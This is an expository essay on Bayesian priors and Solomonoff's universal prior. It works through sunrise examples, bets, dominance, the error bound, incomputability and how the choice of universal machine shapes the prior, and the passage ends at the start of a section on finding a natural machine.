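# Solomonoff induction and priors as measures of caring: does an agent need a single determinate prior?

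## Priors, expected value and two questions about them

Solomonoff induction is a mathematical theory of prediction that Ray Solomonoff published in 1964. A reasoner who follows it starts with every hypothesis that some computer program can generate, gives lower starting weights to hypotheses with longer programs, and revises the weights as observations come in. The starting weights are a *prior*, which is the set of weights an agent gives to possible worlds or hypotheses before it sees any evidence.

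The program lengths, and so the weights, depend on an arbitrary choice of programming language. Some writers conclude that the weights express how much an agent cares about what happens in each possible world, rather than how likely that world is. This reading bears on an older question about what rational choice requires of an agent's prior, including whether it must be a single exact distribution.

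### Ten sunrises

Philosophers have long used the sunrise to argue about priors. The philosopher of science John D. Norton traces the debate from David Hume, who argued that past sunrises give no assurance of future ones, to Richard Price, who used Thomas Bayes's method to compute the odds of another sunrise, and Pierre-Simon Laplace, who gave his own calculation in 1814.

A possible world is a complete way that things could go. In this simplified example, a world is just a record of which days have a sunrise, starting from day 1. In world A the sun rises every day, while in world B it rises every day before day n and never from day n on. David Matolcsi points out in *Probabilities are not the right concept* that laws of nature under which the sun rises until June 1, 2026 and then stops fit the record up to May 31 exactly as well as the ordinary laws do.

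A *credence* is a degree of belief, written as a number from 0 to 1. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* sets out two norms for credences that most Bayesians accept. First, credences over a full list of mutually exclusive possibilities must be non-negative and sum to 1. Second, when an agent learns something, it should set its credence in the possibilities ruled out by the new information to zero and scale up the rest by a common factor.

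The best-known argument for the first norm is that people who break it will buy bets that together lose money whatever happens. An agent with credence 0.75 in a claim and 0.30 in its negation will pay $75 for a ticket worth $100 if the claim is true, and $30 for a ticket worth $100 if it is false. Exactly one ticket pays out, so she spends $105 to get $100.

Some hypotheses only make the evidence more or less probable, without settling it. Bayes' rule covers these as well:

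$$P(H \mid E) = \frac{P(E \mid H)\,P(H)}{P(E)}$$

Here P(H) is the prior credence in hypothesis H, and P(E | H), the *likelihood*, is how probable H makes the evidence E. P(E) is the sum of prior times likelihood over all hypotheses, and dividing by it makes the updated credences sum to 1.

Let day n be day 11, and add a hypothesis C, under which a fair coin toss determines each morning whether the sun rises. Suppose an agent has seen ten sunrises in a row.

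| Hypothesis | Prior | Likelihood of ten sunrises | Prior × likelihood | Credence afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: the sun rises every day | 0.45 | 1 | 0.45 | 0.899 |
| B: it rises on days 1 to 10, then stops | 0.05 | 1 | 0.05 | 0.100 |
| C: a fair coin decides each day | 0.50 | 1/1024 | 0.0005 | 0.001 |

After ten sunrises, C has almost no probability left, but the ratio of A to B is still nine to one, as it was before the first. Both worlds gave the evidence a likelihood of 1, so Bayes' rule multiplied their probabilities by the same factor. Even if day n were a million days away, the ratio would stay at its prior value until then, because A and B predict every earlier observation equally well.

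### A bet on day 11

That leftover ratio matters once the agent has to act. The *utility* of an outcome is a number for how good it is to the agent. To get the *expected utility* of an option, multiply the agent's credence in each possible world by the option's utility in that world, then add up the results. *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp* (Elga 2010) describes the standard account, on which a perfectly rational agent always takes an option whose expected utility is at least as high as that of any other.

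Before dawn on day 11, someone offers the agent from the table a bet. She gains 1 unit of utility if the sun rises and loses 20 if it doesn't; refusing is worth 0. Ignoring the remnant of C, she has credence 0.9 in A and 0.1 in B, so accepting has an expected utility of 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 20 = −1.1, and she should refuse. A second agent started with A and B at ninety-nine to one. His expected utility from accepting is 0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 20 = 0.79, so he should accept. Both have seen the same sunrises, applied the same rule and calculated correctly, but they choose differently because their priors put their credence in B on opposite sides of the break-even point, 1/21.

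(The stakes are in utility because dollars would spoil the example: money won't buy much on a morning without a sun. Matolcsi makes the same complaint about betting on hyperinflation.)

Picking a neutral prior does not avoid the problem, because there is more than one way to be neutral. Laplace assumed that the sun rises with some fixed but unknown frequency and treated all frequencies as equally likely. After s sunrises in s days, this gives a probability of (s + 1)/(s + 2) for the next one, or 11/12 after ten sunrises. The article *Laplace's Rule of Succession* mentions another neutral prior, the Jeffreys prior, which puts more weight on frequencies near 0 and 1 and gives (s + ½)/(s + 1), or 21/22 after ten sunrises. The bet is worth taking above a probability of 20/21, so an agent with Laplace's prior refuses it (accepting has an expected utility of −0.75), while an agent with the Jeffreys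 prior accepts it (about +0.05).

Both of these priors give world A zero weight, because each spreads its weight smoothly over a continuum of frequencies and "always" is a single point on it. The same article suggests that Laplace should perhaps have treated "the Sun always rises" as especially likely from the start. That may well be right, but it is a judgment about the prior that doesn't come from the observed sunrises.

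### Why equal weights fail

The obvious proposal, to give every hypothesis the same weight and then update on the evidence, runs into trouble even when the hypotheses are few, because the weights depend on how one divides up the possibilities. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example, adapted from Bas van Fraassen, in which you know only that a square's side is between 1 and 4 centimetres long. If you divide the possibilities by length into three bands of one centimetre, your credence that the side is under 2 centimetres is 1/3. If you divide them by area into fifteen bands of one square centimetre, the side is under 2 centimetres in three of the bands, so your credence is 1/5.

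The proposal fails when there are infinitely many hypotheses. Suppose we replace the single world B with one world for each day on which the sun might stop, so that in B₁ it never rises, in B₂ it rises once, and so on without end. If every world gets the same positive weight, however small, the total is infinite, when it should be 1. At one in a million each, the first million worlds already add up to 1, and infinitely many remain. If every world gets zero instead, the total is zero, and Bayes' rule can never raise any of the weights, because zero times any likelihood is zero.

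Bruno de Finetti, one of the founders of the subjective theory of probability, didn't accept this as a refutation. He imagined a fair lottery with infinitely many tickets, in which each ticket should surely get credence zero although one of them is certain to win. He concluded that the credences of infinitely many exclusive possibilities don't have to add up to the credence that one of them is true. His conclusion is still disputed, and Easwaran, among others, has argued that the lottery is only an apparent counterexample. But de Finetti's conclusion is little help to an agent deciding on a bet, because if B₁₁ and B₁₂ both start at zero, the ratio between them is zero over zero, which is undefined.

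So the weights have to be very unequal, because at most a thousand hypotheses can each have a weight of a thousandth or more. One prior that works gives A a weight of 1/2, B₁ 1/4, B₂ 1/8, and so on, halving each time, for a total of 1. Updating this prior looks like sensible learning from experience. Ten sunrises rule out B₁ to B₁₀, which raises the credence in A from 1/2 to about 0.999 and leaves a 1 in 2,050 chance that the sun stops on day 11.

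If we swap the weights of B₁ and B₁₁, B₁₁ gets 1/4 and the total is still 1. But after the same ten sunrises, the chance that the sun stops on day 11 is now about one in three. We still need a rule for which worlds come early in the order and so get the larger weights.

### One correct prior, or one exact prior

Both orderings satisfy the two norms, so the norms give no reason to prefer either. They also permit much stranger priors. Bradley (2022), in *How to be an imprecise impermissivist*, describes a prior over two coin tosses in which seeing one result makes the same result less likely on the next toss. With his free parameter set at 1 percent, two heads and two tails get a credence of 0.005 each, and the two mixed results get 0.495 each. Before any toss, heads has an even chance. After one head, the credence in a second head drops to 1 percent, yet no bet can guarantee this agent a loss.

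*Subjective* Bayesians hold that every coherent prior is permissible, including this one. *Objective* Bayesians add further norms to narrow the set of permissible priors, though the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that many of them, such as Rudolf Carnap and E. T. Jaynes, weren't committed to narrowing it to a single prior.

The question of uniqueness is whether the narrowing leaves a *unique prior*, one that is correct for every rational agent. Philosophers often put the question in terms of evidence. *Impermissive Bayesianism* uses the name "Evidential Uniqueness" for the thesis that an agent's evidence alone should determine her state of belief. The two versions are connected because agents who share a prior and follow Bayes' rule will agree whenever they have the same evidence.

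Determinacy is a separate matter. It concerns a single agent: must she have exactly one prior, precise to the last decimal place, or could her state be one that no single distribution captures? A *determinate prior* is a single exact distribution held by one agent, whether or not other agents may hold another. An *indeterminate prior*, which theorists usually model with a set of distributions, is the alternative. Elga, who argues that perfect rationality requires determinate credences, stops to say that his thesis doesn't entail uniqueness. Several credence functions might be permissible on the same evidence, so long as each of them is exact. (He grants in a footnote that there may be difficulties in holding the one without the other, and doesn't pursue them.)

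That makes four possible positions. Take the credence, before dawn on day 11, that the sun won't rise.

- Unique and determinate: there is one correct number, say 1 in 2,050, and an agent with any other number has made a mistake.
- Determinate but not unique: one agent may be at 1 percent and another at 10 percent without either being irrational, but each must have some exact number.
- Unique but indeterminate: the correct state is a range, say from 1 to 10 percent, and every rational agent must have that range and no other.
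- Neither: one agent may hold a range from 1 to 10 percent, another a range from 5 to 20, and a third an exact 3 percent.

The "unique but indeterminate" position has a natural motivation. If any probability between 1 and 10 percent looks reasonable, perhaps the reasonable response is to refuse to choose among them, and perhaps this holds for everybody. Castro and Hart (2019), in *The imprecise impermissivist's dilemma*, describe and criticise this move. Bradley defends a version of it.

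People confuse the two questions because both usually start from the same complaint, that nothing singles out 1 percent over 2 percent. Some infer that agents are free to pick either number, which denies uniqueness, while others infer that an agent should pick neither, which denies determinacy. The complaint alone isn't enough to decide between these inferences, so an argument that no prior is correct for everyone leaves open whether each agent needs an exact one.

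### Programs and universal machines

Hypotheses are traditionally ranked by simplicity before any evidence comes in. A world where the sun always rises seems simpler than one where it stops rising on some particular day, so the first world should get more weight. Turning this into numbers requires a measure of simplicity, and Solomonoff's measure comes from computing.

A *bit string* is a sequence of zeros and ones. If 1 stands for a day with a sunrise and 0 for a day without, world A is an endless run of ones, and world B (with n = 11) is ten ones followed by zeros for ever. A *program* is a finite list of instructions that a computer can carry out, and computers store it as a bit string. "Print 1 for ever" is a program for world A. "Print 1 ten times, then print 0 for ever" is a program for world B, and it is longer, partly because it has to contain the number ten. If the sun stopped rising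 after a million days instead, the number alone would take twenty bits to write out. A program's length in bits roughly measures how much one has to specify to get the world it describes.

The number of bits a program takes depends on the machine that runs it, because machines have different built-in instructions. A *universal machine* can run every program of every other computer, given a suitable translating prefix. For example, an emulator acts as a prefix that lets a modern laptop run an old console game. For any given pair of machines, the prefix has a fixed length, however long the program is. Ordinary computers are universal if one ignores their memory limits, and the idealised version without those limits is called a universal Turing machine.

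Solomonoff's *universal prior* weights each bit string by the programs that produce it on a chosen universal machine, with shorter programs counting for more. On a machine with an ordinary set of instructions, world A gets more weight than world B. But a universal machine can also have a one-bit command for "ten ones, then zeros for ever", and on that machine world B has the shorter program. Matolcsi gives the example of a machine with Bigfoot built into its programming language, so that a very short program can describe the laws of physics plus Bigfoot standing in the next room.

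## How Solomonoff's universal prior works

The universal prior of a bit string is the probability that a universal machine's output begins with that string when the machine's program is generated by tossing a fair coin for each bit. Any particular 10-bit program comes up with probability 2⁻¹⁰, or about one in a thousand, and any particular 20-bit program with a probability of about one in a million. Data that some short program can produce is therefore much more likely to appear than data that only long programs can produce.

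### Random bits as a program

The universal prior goes back to *A Formal Theory of Inductive Inference, Part I*, in which Solomonoff (1964) proposed four models of prediction. One of them gives a sequence of symbols a prior probability that depends on the length of the input a universal Turing machine needs to print it. Solomonoff acknowledges in the abstract that the paper contains few rigorous results, and *On the Existence and Convergence Computable Universal Priors* credits Leonid Levin with fixing a flaw in the original definition. Wood, Sunehag and Hutter (2011) give the version that is now standard in *(Non-)Equivalence of Universal Priors*.

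Their machine reads its program from a one-way tape, writes its output on another one-way tape, and has a third tape for rough work. It can't go back and erase what it has printed, so the output only ever grows. (Machines of this kind are called *monotone*.) It can start printing before it has read the whole input, and it may never ask for more than the first few bits. Call the universal machine U and the prior M. Then

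$$M(x) = \sum_{p\,:\,U(p)=x*} 2^{-\ell(p)}$$

where ℓ(p) is the length of program p in bits, and U(p) = x* means that the output of p begins with x. The sum runs over *minimal* programs only. A program is minimal for x if, without its last bit, it would no longer make the machine print all of x. The restriction prevents double counting: if the one-bit program 0 prints ones for ever, then 00 and 01 do so too, but a coin that lands on either of them has already landed on 0.

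After seeing a string x, the predicted probability that the next bit is 1 is M(x1)/M(x), where x1 is x followed by a 1. This calculation has the same effect as Bayes' rule, because it discards the programs whose output conflicts with x and scales up the weights of the rest.

### A machine with five programs

A universal machine has infinitely many programs, too many to add up by hand, so this example uses a toy machine with only five. As before, 1 stands for a day with a sunrise and 0 for a day without one.

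| Program | What the machine prints | Chance of tossing it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 for ever | 1/2 |
| 10 | 1, 1, then 0 for ever | 1/4 |
| 110 | 1, 1, then nothing more | 1/8 |
| 1110 | 0 for ever | 1/16 |
| 1111 | a copy of whatever coin tosses come next | 1/16 |

An agent has seen two sunrises, so x = 11. The first three programs all print 11. The last one prints it if the next two tosses are both 1, which makes 111111 a minimal program for 11, with a length of six bits. So

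$$M(11) = \tfrac12 + \tfrac14 + \tfrac18 + \tfrac1{64} = \tfrac{57}{64}$$

For a third sunrise, only the first program and the copying program are left, and the copying program now needs seven bits. For a third day without a sunrise, the second program takes the place of the first:

$$M(111) = \tfrac12 + \tfrac1{128} = \tfrac{65}{128}, \qquad M(110) = \tfrac14 + \tfrac1{128} = \tfrac{33}{128}$$

The agent divides each by M(11), which gives a probability of 65/114, or about 0.57, for a sunrise on day 3 and 33/114, or about 0.29, for no sunrise. If the sun rises, the second program is ruled out, and the probability of a sunrise on day 4 increases to 129/130, or about 0.99.

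### Programs that stop printing

The two probabilities for day 3 add up to 0.86. The missing 0.14 belongs to program 110, which printed two ones and will print nothing more. It is consistent with everything the agent has seen, but it predicts neither a 1 nor a 0.

This is why M is a semimeasure and not an ordinary probability distribution. A *semimeasure* gives every bit string a non-negative number. The empty string gets at most 1, and for every string x, the numbers for x0 and x1 add up to at most the number for x. If the empty string gets exactly 1 and the two numbers always add up to exactly the number for x, the semimeasure is a *measure*, which is an ordinary probability distribution.

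In the toy example, the shortfall appears only after the string 11, but on a universal machine it appears after every string. Wood and colleagues prove this with a short construction. To any program that prints x and possibly more, they add an opening instruction that runs the program until it has printed as many bits as x has, and then stops. The combined program is longer than the original by a number of bits that depends only on the length of x, so programs that stop right after x always make up a positive share of M(x).

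To remove the shortfall, Solomonoff, in *Three Kinds of Probabilistic Induction*, shares out the missing weight at each step in proportion to the weights that remain:

$$M'(x1) = M'(x)\,\frac{M(x1)}{M(x0) + M(x1)}$$

The same formula with M(x0) in the numerator gives M′(x0), and M′ of the empty string is 1. In the toy example, the probability of a third sunrise rises from 0.57 to 65/98, or about 0.66, and the probability of no sunrise rises from 0.29 to about 0.34. The odds between the two stay at 65 to 33.

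Normalising changes the odds between longer histories, because only some of them pass through a shortfall. On the toy machine, three sunrises (111) have 6.5 times the weight of two dark days (00) before normalising, and about 7.6 times afterwards. Solomonoff acknowledges that other ways of normalising are possible, but prefers this one because it gives the best guarantee of accurate predictions. One can also leave M unnormalised and interpret the missing share as the chance that the data end there, or as a measure of ignorance.

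### The same prior as a weighted mixture

Each row of the toy table is also a hypothesis about the data, with the last column as its prior. The first hypothesis gives probability 1 to any string of ones, and the last says that the data are fair coin tosses, so it gives every two-bit string probability 1/4. Weighting each hypothesis's probability for 11 by its prior gives the same answer as before:

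$$\tfrac12\cdot1 + \tfrac14\cdot1 + \tfrac18\cdot1 + \tfrac1{16}\cdot0 + \tfrac1{16}\cdot\tfrac14 = \tfrac{57}{64}$$

On a universal machine, the hypotheses are all the *lower semicomputable* semimeasures. A semimeasure ν is lower semicomputable if some algorithm, given any string x, produces a sequence of estimates that never decrease and that converge to ν(x). The algorithm doesn't have to show how close each estimate is.

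The computable measures, for which an algorithm can work out every probability to any desired accuracy, would be a more natural class than this one, but no algorithm can list exactly those measures. A program belongs on the list only if it always goes on to deliver the next probability instead of getting stuck, and no general method can check this. Solomonoff meets the same obstacle with functions and also sums over a larger class, which includes functions that sometimes fail to give an answer. Monotone machines are easy to list because each has a finite description. Their list covers the class we need, because feeding coin tosses to a monotone machine always produces a lower semicomputable semimeasure, and every lower semicomputable semimeasure comes from some monotone machine in this way (ignoring a technicality about the empty string).

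Wood and colleagues derive the mixture from the coin-tossing definition in a few lines. Number the monotone machines T₁, T₂ and so on. Every program on which U prints anything has two parts: a code I(i), which tells U to imitate machine Tᵢ, and then an input for Tᵢ. The code is *self-delimiting*, which means that U can tell where it ends. Random tosses produce I(i) with probability 2 to the power of minus its length. From then on, U behaves exactly like Tᵢ on random input, so its output begins with x with probability νᵢ(x), where νᵢ is the semimeasure that belongs to Tᵢ. Adding up over all machines gives

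$$M(x) = \sum_i 2^{-\ell(I(i))}\,\nu_i(x)$$

Conversely, any mixture that gives every lower semicomputable semimeasure a positive weight is exactly the M of some universal machine, provided the weights sum to at most 1 and an algorithm can approximate them from below. Wood and colleagues prove this by constructing the machine. Earlier proofs had shown only that the two definitions agree up to a constant factor.

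*Universal Learning Theory* (2011) gives each hypothesis ν the weight 2^(−K(ν)), which is the best-known choice. K(ν) is the *Kolmogorov complexity* of ν, the length in bits of the shortest self-delimiting program that computes it. A hypothesis that takes ten more bits to describe than another gets about a thousandth of the other's weight.

### Dominance

If you delete every term of the mixture except one, what is left can't be larger than the whole. So for any computable measure μ,

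$$M(x) \ge c\,2^{-K(\mu)}\,\mu(x) \quad \text{for every string } x$$

where c is a positive constant that depends on neither x nor μ. It allows for the difference between U's own codes and the shortest programs. This property is *dominance*: M is never smaller than a fixed positive fraction of μ, however long the string gets. On the toy machine, the fair-coin hypothesis has weight 1/16, so M gives every string of n bits at least 2⁻ⁿ/16.

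Dominance avoids the problem with equal weights over infinitely many hypotheses, where every weight was zero and no evidence could raise it. Here, every hypothesis starts with a positive weight, so enough favourable evidence can make up for a low one. If μ is the true source of the data, M's total log loss exceeds that of someone who knew μ from the beginning by at most K(μ) bits (plus a constant), however much data arrives.

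### The error bound

According to *New Error Bounds for Solomonoff Prediction*, Solomonoff proved a bound on M's total prediction error 14 years after the original paper. The bound applies when a computable measure μ generates the data one bit at a time. The error for each bit is the squared difference between the probabilities that μ and M give to a 1, given the earlier bits. The theorem limits the expected sum of these errors over the whole infinite sequence.

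Let pₜ and qₜ be the probabilities that μ and M, respectively, assign to a 1 at step t, given the bits so far. The proof has three steps.

1. For a single bit, a standard inequality says that

$$2(p-q)^2 \le p\ln\frac{p}{q} + (1-p)\ln\frac{1-p}{1-q}$$

The right-hand side is the *relative entropy*, the logarithm of the ratio of μ's probability to M's, averaged over what μ might produce. Because M is a semimeasure, its probability for a 0 may be less than 1 − q. That only makes the right-hand side larger, so the inequality still holds.

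2. Add this up over the first n bits and take the expectation under μ. The logarithms of the one-step ratios add up to the logarithm of their product, and the product is just μ's probability for the whole string divided by M's:

$$2\,\mathbb{E}_\mu \sum_{t=1}^{n}(p_t-q_t)^2 \le \mathbb{E}_\mu \ln\frac{\mu(x_{1:n})}{M(x_{1:n})}$$

3. By dominance, the ratio on the right is never more than 2^(K(μ))/c, whatever the string and however large n is. Taking the logarithm and dividing by 2 gives

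$$\mathbb{E}_\mu \sum_{t=1}^{\infty}(p_t-q_t)^2 \le \frac{\ln 2}{2}\,K(\mu) + \text{constant}$$

Suppose the shortest program for the source is 100 bits long, about the size of 12 characters of plain text. If we ignore the constant, the expected total squared error is at most 100 × 0.693/2, or about 35, even if the data never end. An error of 0.1 squares to 0.01, so on average M should be off by 0.1 or more on at most about 3,500 bits. Over the first million bits, the mean squared error is at most 0.000035. If the constant adds the equivalent of 10 bits, this bound on the total rises by 3.5.

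The toy machine satisfies this bound. If the sun rises every day, the true hypothesis has weight 1/2, and the bound is (ln 2)/2, or about 0.35. The squared errors add up to 0.19, nearly all of it from day 3, when the agent had to consider that the sun might stop rising or that the data might end. With the normalised prior, the total is 0.12. Normalising can only raise the probability of a string, so it can only improve the dominance constant. Solomonoff had this guarantee in mind when he chose his method, and he credits Peter Gács with proving the bound for the unnormalised version.

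The bound limits the total error but doesn't determine when the errors occur. Only the smoothed-out trend of the errors must fall faster than 1/n, where n is the length of the data, although Solomonoff writes that the errors in individual bits must. Suppose the source is a world where the sun rises a million times and then stops. On an ordinary machine, M will give a sunrise a probability close to 1 on the first dark morning, so its error that day will be close to 1. The theorem permits this because the program for such a world has to contain the number a million, which raises K(μ), and with it the bound, enough to allow one more large error. The bound therefore gives an agent betting on day 11 no guarantee about M's error that day.

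The theorem also holds for priors other than Solomonoff's, because the proof uses only the dominance of M. Wood and colleagues show that some dominant priors are not the universal prior of any machine. Their example changes a dominant prior so that the first bit is a 0 or a 1 with probability exactly one half each. The result still dominates every hypothesis in the class, but it isn't a universal prior, because its probabilities for the first bit add up to one and a universal prior's always add up to less.

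### What the theorem assumes

The main assumption is that the data come from a computable source, meaning that an algorithm can calculate, to any accuracy, the probability of each next bit given the previous ones. A computable source can still be random. A fair coin is computable, and so is a coin with a bias of 1/3, but a coin whose bias no algorithm can approximate is not. If the source isn't computable, it doesn't appear in the mixture, so step 3 of the proof doesn't apply. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) notes that M's predictions can still converge for some incomputable sources.

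The source also has to keep producing data. *A Technical Introduction to Solomonoff Induction without K-Complexity* points out that this seems to exclude a universe that ends in a big crunch. It suggests treating such a universe as one that outputs zeros forever after its end, though its author says the details are unchecked.

The bound holds for each computable source, even if an adversary who knows M picks the one that causes the most trouble. The coin tosses define the weights, and the theorem doesn't assume that anyone chose the source by tossing coins. The adversary can still make the bound very loose by picking a source with a huge K(μ), and an agent normally doesn't know what K(μ) is. Solomonoff gives the example of a system that has answered many algebra questions until its errors are small, and then gets questions about linguistics. A source that covers both subjects has a much longer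 description than one that covers only algebra, so a new round of large errors is consistent with the theorem.

There is a related guarantee that needs no assumption about the source. Sterkenburg (2018), in *Universal Prediction*, distinguishes a method that does nearly as well as someone who knew the true source, which he calls universal reliability, from a method that does nearly as well as any rival method on whatever data turn up, which he calls universal optimality. Dominance gives a version of the second. Suppose a forecaster who gave probability p to what actually happened pays a penalty of −log₂ p, so that a 50 percent forecast costs 1 bit and a 25 percent forecast costs 2. The penalties over a whole sequence add up to −log₂ of the probability that the forecaster gave to the entire string. Taking logarithms of the dominance inequality, we get

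$$-\log_2 M(x) \le -\log_2 \mu(x) + K(\mu) + \text{constant}$$

Here μ is any rival forecaster that an algorithm can implement, and x is any data. A rival with a 100-bit description can never get more than 100 bits (plus the constant) ahead of M, even if the data come from an incomputable source. This doesn't guarantee that M predicts such data well, because every computable rival might predict them badly too. Still, the bound supports Vitányi's claim about Solomonoff's work, in *A General System for Machine Learning*, that one universal distribution can replace any computable prior and give almost the same predictions.

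K(μ) and the constant both depend on the choice of universal machine, so these guarantees carry that choice with them.

### Why nobody can compute it

M is itself lower semicomputable. An algorithm can approximate M(x) by running all programs in parallel, giving the first program one step, then the first two programs another step each, then the first three, and so on. Whenever it finds a new minimal program that prints x, it adds 2 to the power of minus the program's length to a running total. This total never falls, and it converges to M(x).

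But you can never tell how far the estimate still is from the true value. On the toy machine, the table shows that program 110 will never print a third bit. On a universal machine, a short program might run for a billion years without printing anything and then print exactly the string you're waiting for, and no general method can distinguish it from a program that never prints anything. Normalising makes this slightly worse, because M′ divides one rising estimate by a sum that also rises, so the approximations can go down as well as up.

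No algorithm can compute M's probability of a 1 to within 0.1 for any string so far, because that would contradict the error bound. Suppose one could. We could then build a sequence by running the algorithm at each step and writing a 0 if its answer is at least 0.5 and a 1 if it is lower. M's probability of a 1 would be wrong by at least 0.4 every time, giving a squared error of at least 0.16 per step. But the sequence is built by an algorithm, so it is a computable source with some finite K, and the theorem makes its total squared error finite. If K were 100 and the constant zero, the total would exceed the bound by the 217th bit. Building the data to defeat the predictor in this way is called a diagonal argument, and Sterkenburg's thesis starts from a famous one that Hilary Putnam used against Carnap's inductive logic.

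For any predictor that a computer can run, the same construction gives a computable sequence on which that predictor does badly at every step. Solomonoff claims that incomputability "in no way inhibits its use for practical prediction" (abstract of a 2009 paper, in *Abstracts of Selected Publications*). Elsewhere he advises searching for the hypotheses with the largest total weight in whatever time is available. That may well be good practical advice, but the guarantee above applies to M, and anyone who follows the advice is using a different predictor.

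### Many priors over worlds, one prior over data

M is a prior over strings of data. To treat it as a prior over worlds, one has to specify which part of its weight belongs to which world, because M doesn't determine this.

*A Technical Introduction to Solomonoff Induction without K-Complexity* gives an example that can be put in terms of sunrises. The first hypothesis is that the sun rises every day, the second is that it never rises, and the third is that a single fair coin toss at the beginning of time decides between those two outcomes. One agent gives each hypothesis a prior of 1/3. Another gives the first two 1/2 each and the third 0. Both agents give probability 1/2 to a sunrise on day 1, and if they see one, both become certain that the sun will rise on every later day. The two agents assign the same probability to every string of data.

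They still disagree about the world. After one sunrise, the second agent is certain that the sun was always going to rise. The first agent gives that hypothesis a probability of 2/3 and gives the remaining 1/3 to a world where the sun might not have risen. No later observation will change these probabilities.

Many different weightings give the same full mixture, because many of the hypotheses in it are mixtures of others. M is a lower semicomputable semimeasure, so it appears on its own list of hypotheses. One could give M a weight of 99 percent and divide the other 1 percent among all the hypotheses in their original proportions, and the mixture would still be exactly M. *A generalized characterization of algorithmic probability* (2015) proves more generally that M is a weighted mixture over any list of the lower semicomputable semimeasures that comes from a list of all monotone machines.

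The universal prior leaves open whether the world contains any chance. According to *Universal Learning Theory*, a mixture over deterministic computable sequences alone is as rich as the mixture over all lower semicomputable semimeasures, so adding the fair-coin hypothesis to it makes it no richer. One agent can therefore believe in chancy laws of nature while another believes that every world is deterministic, and their predictions can still agree up to a constant factor.

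Readers of the *Technical Introduction* objected that a difference like this doesn't matter, because two priors that give every string of data the same probability will always make the same predictions. I think the objection is right about prediction, and the author's reply concedes that the data probabilities are the same.

 

The split matters, however, if an agent's utility depends on more than its own observations. The *Technical Introduction* notes that for an agent inside a universe, a hypothesis has to describe both the universe and the agent's location in it, because the data are only what that agent observes. Two quite different universes can therefore produce the same data.

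Suppose two programs simulate universes that will always look the same to the agent. In the first, a distant planet has inhabitants the agent will never detect, while in the second the planet is empty. On one universal machine, the first program is 10 bits long and the second is 12, so the odds are four to one that the planet is inhabited. A second machine swaps the two programs. Every input still gives the same output, so M doesn't change, but the odds are now four to one that the planet is empty.

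The agent can send the planet a shipment but will never learn the result. Sending it lowers utility by 2 units, but the shipment adds 5 units if anyone is there. If these two universes are the only candidates, the expected utility of sending it is 0.8 × 5 − 2 = 2 with the first machine's weights and 0.2 × 5 − 2 = −1 with the second's.

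## The choices the universal prior leaves open

Solomonoff's formula gives an exact prior once someone picks a universal machine, and it covers only worlds that a program can generate. Its defenders usually reply that the choice of machine makes a limited difference, and they can cite a theorem that bounds the difference.

### The length of a translator

Suppose U and V are two universal machines. Because U is universal, there is a prefix t, called a translator, that makes U run the rest of its input as V would. If a program p prints the string x on V, then t followed by p prints x on U. So the shortest program for x on U is at most ℓ(t) bits longer than the shortest one on V. The same argument works in the other direction with a different translator. The lengths of the shortest programs for x on the two machines therefore differ by at most the length of the longer translator, which is the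 same for every x. This result is called the *invariance theorem*.

The priors inherit the theorem. V's prior is one of the hypotheses in U's mixture, with a weight of 2 to the power of −ℓ(t), so

$$M_U(x) \ge 2^{-\ell(t)}\,M_V(x) \quad \text{for every string } x$$

and every universal prior dominates every other.

The constant doesn't grow with the data, but Sterkenburg (2026) explains in *Solomonoff Induction* that whether this makes it harmless depends on whether you fix the machines or the data first. If you fix two machines, the difference per bit of data shrinks to nothing as the data grows. But you can make the difference as large as you like by choosing the machines after the data is fixed.

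Müller's *Stationary Algorithmic Probability* gives an extreme example. If s is the result of a million coin tosses, an ordinary machine almost certainly has no short program for s, so its prior for s is around 2^(−1,000,000). A second machine prints s if its first input bit is 0, and otherwise runs the ordinary machine on the remaining bits. This machine is also universal, but its prior for s is more than 1/2. The invariance theorem still holds, because the translator that lets the ordinary machine simulate the second one has to contain s and is about a million bits long.

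Two machines can disagree widely even when the translators between them are short. Suppose U and V can imitate each other with 10-bit prefixes. U's weight for "the sun rises tomorrow" can be up to 2¹⁰ times V's, while its weight for "the sun doesn't rise" can be as little as 2⁻¹⁰ times V's. Their odds for tomorrow can therefore differ by a factor of up to 2²⁰, or about a million.

The convergence theorem guarantees that two such agents will eventually agree if a computable source generates the data. Without that assumption, they may never agree. Sterkenburg notes that for any two universal priors, there are infinite sequences on which their predictions never converge.

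### A machine with a favourite world

One can build a universal machine to favour any computable source ν. Call the machine V, and let it begin by reading up to k bits of its input. If all k bits are zeros, V runs U on the rest. As soon as it meets a 1 among them, it produces data from ν instead, using the remaining input as coin tosses if ν involves chance. A fair coin gives k zeros in a row with probability 2⁻ᵏ, so

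$$M_V(x) = 2^{-k}\,M_U(x) + (1-2^{-k})\,\nu(x)$$

With k = 10, the favoured source gets a weight of 1023/1024. V is still universal, because any program for U also runs on V when prefixed with ten zeros. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, prove more generally that mixing any lower semicomputable source into a universal mixture gives another universal mixture.

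Let ν be world B, where the sun rises on the first ten days and never again. After ten sunrises, an agent who uses V with k = 10 gives an eleventh a probability of at most 1 in 1,024. If the sun rises on day 11, that rules out ν, and from then on her predictions are exactly those of U. Her total log loss is then 10 bits higher than that of an agent who used U all along.

A larger k allows more mistakes. Let k be 1,000, and let ν be a source on which each day is dark with probability 0.999, independently of the others. Each sunrise reduces ν's relative weight by a factor of 1,000, or just under 10 bits. But ν starts 1,000 bits ahead, so it takes at least a hundred sunrises to erase that lead. On each of the first hundred mornings, this agent is about 99.9 percent sure that the sun won't rise, and she is wrong. A thousand bits is only 125 characters of plain text, and an interpreter that lets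 one ordinary programming language run another is normally much longer than that.

The same trick works for the machine with Bigfoot built in, from *Probabilities are not the right concept*. A lifetime of rooms without Bigfoot need not count against such a machine. Let ν imitate U exactly up to the present moment and then produce what you would see if Bigfoot were next door. ν gives every past observation the same probability as U does, so past observations can't lower its weight relative to U's. With k = 1, ν's weight is still 1/2, as it was at the start.

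Matolcsi imagines a friend who says there is a 50 percent chance that Bigfoot is in the next room, and he wants a substantive argument against the friend. Convergence doesn't provide one, because the two of them will agree only after somebody opens the door, and they have to decide whether to open it before that.

### The search for a natural machine

These machines are obviously contrived. It is harder to say what is contrived about them without appealing to another machine that one already favours.

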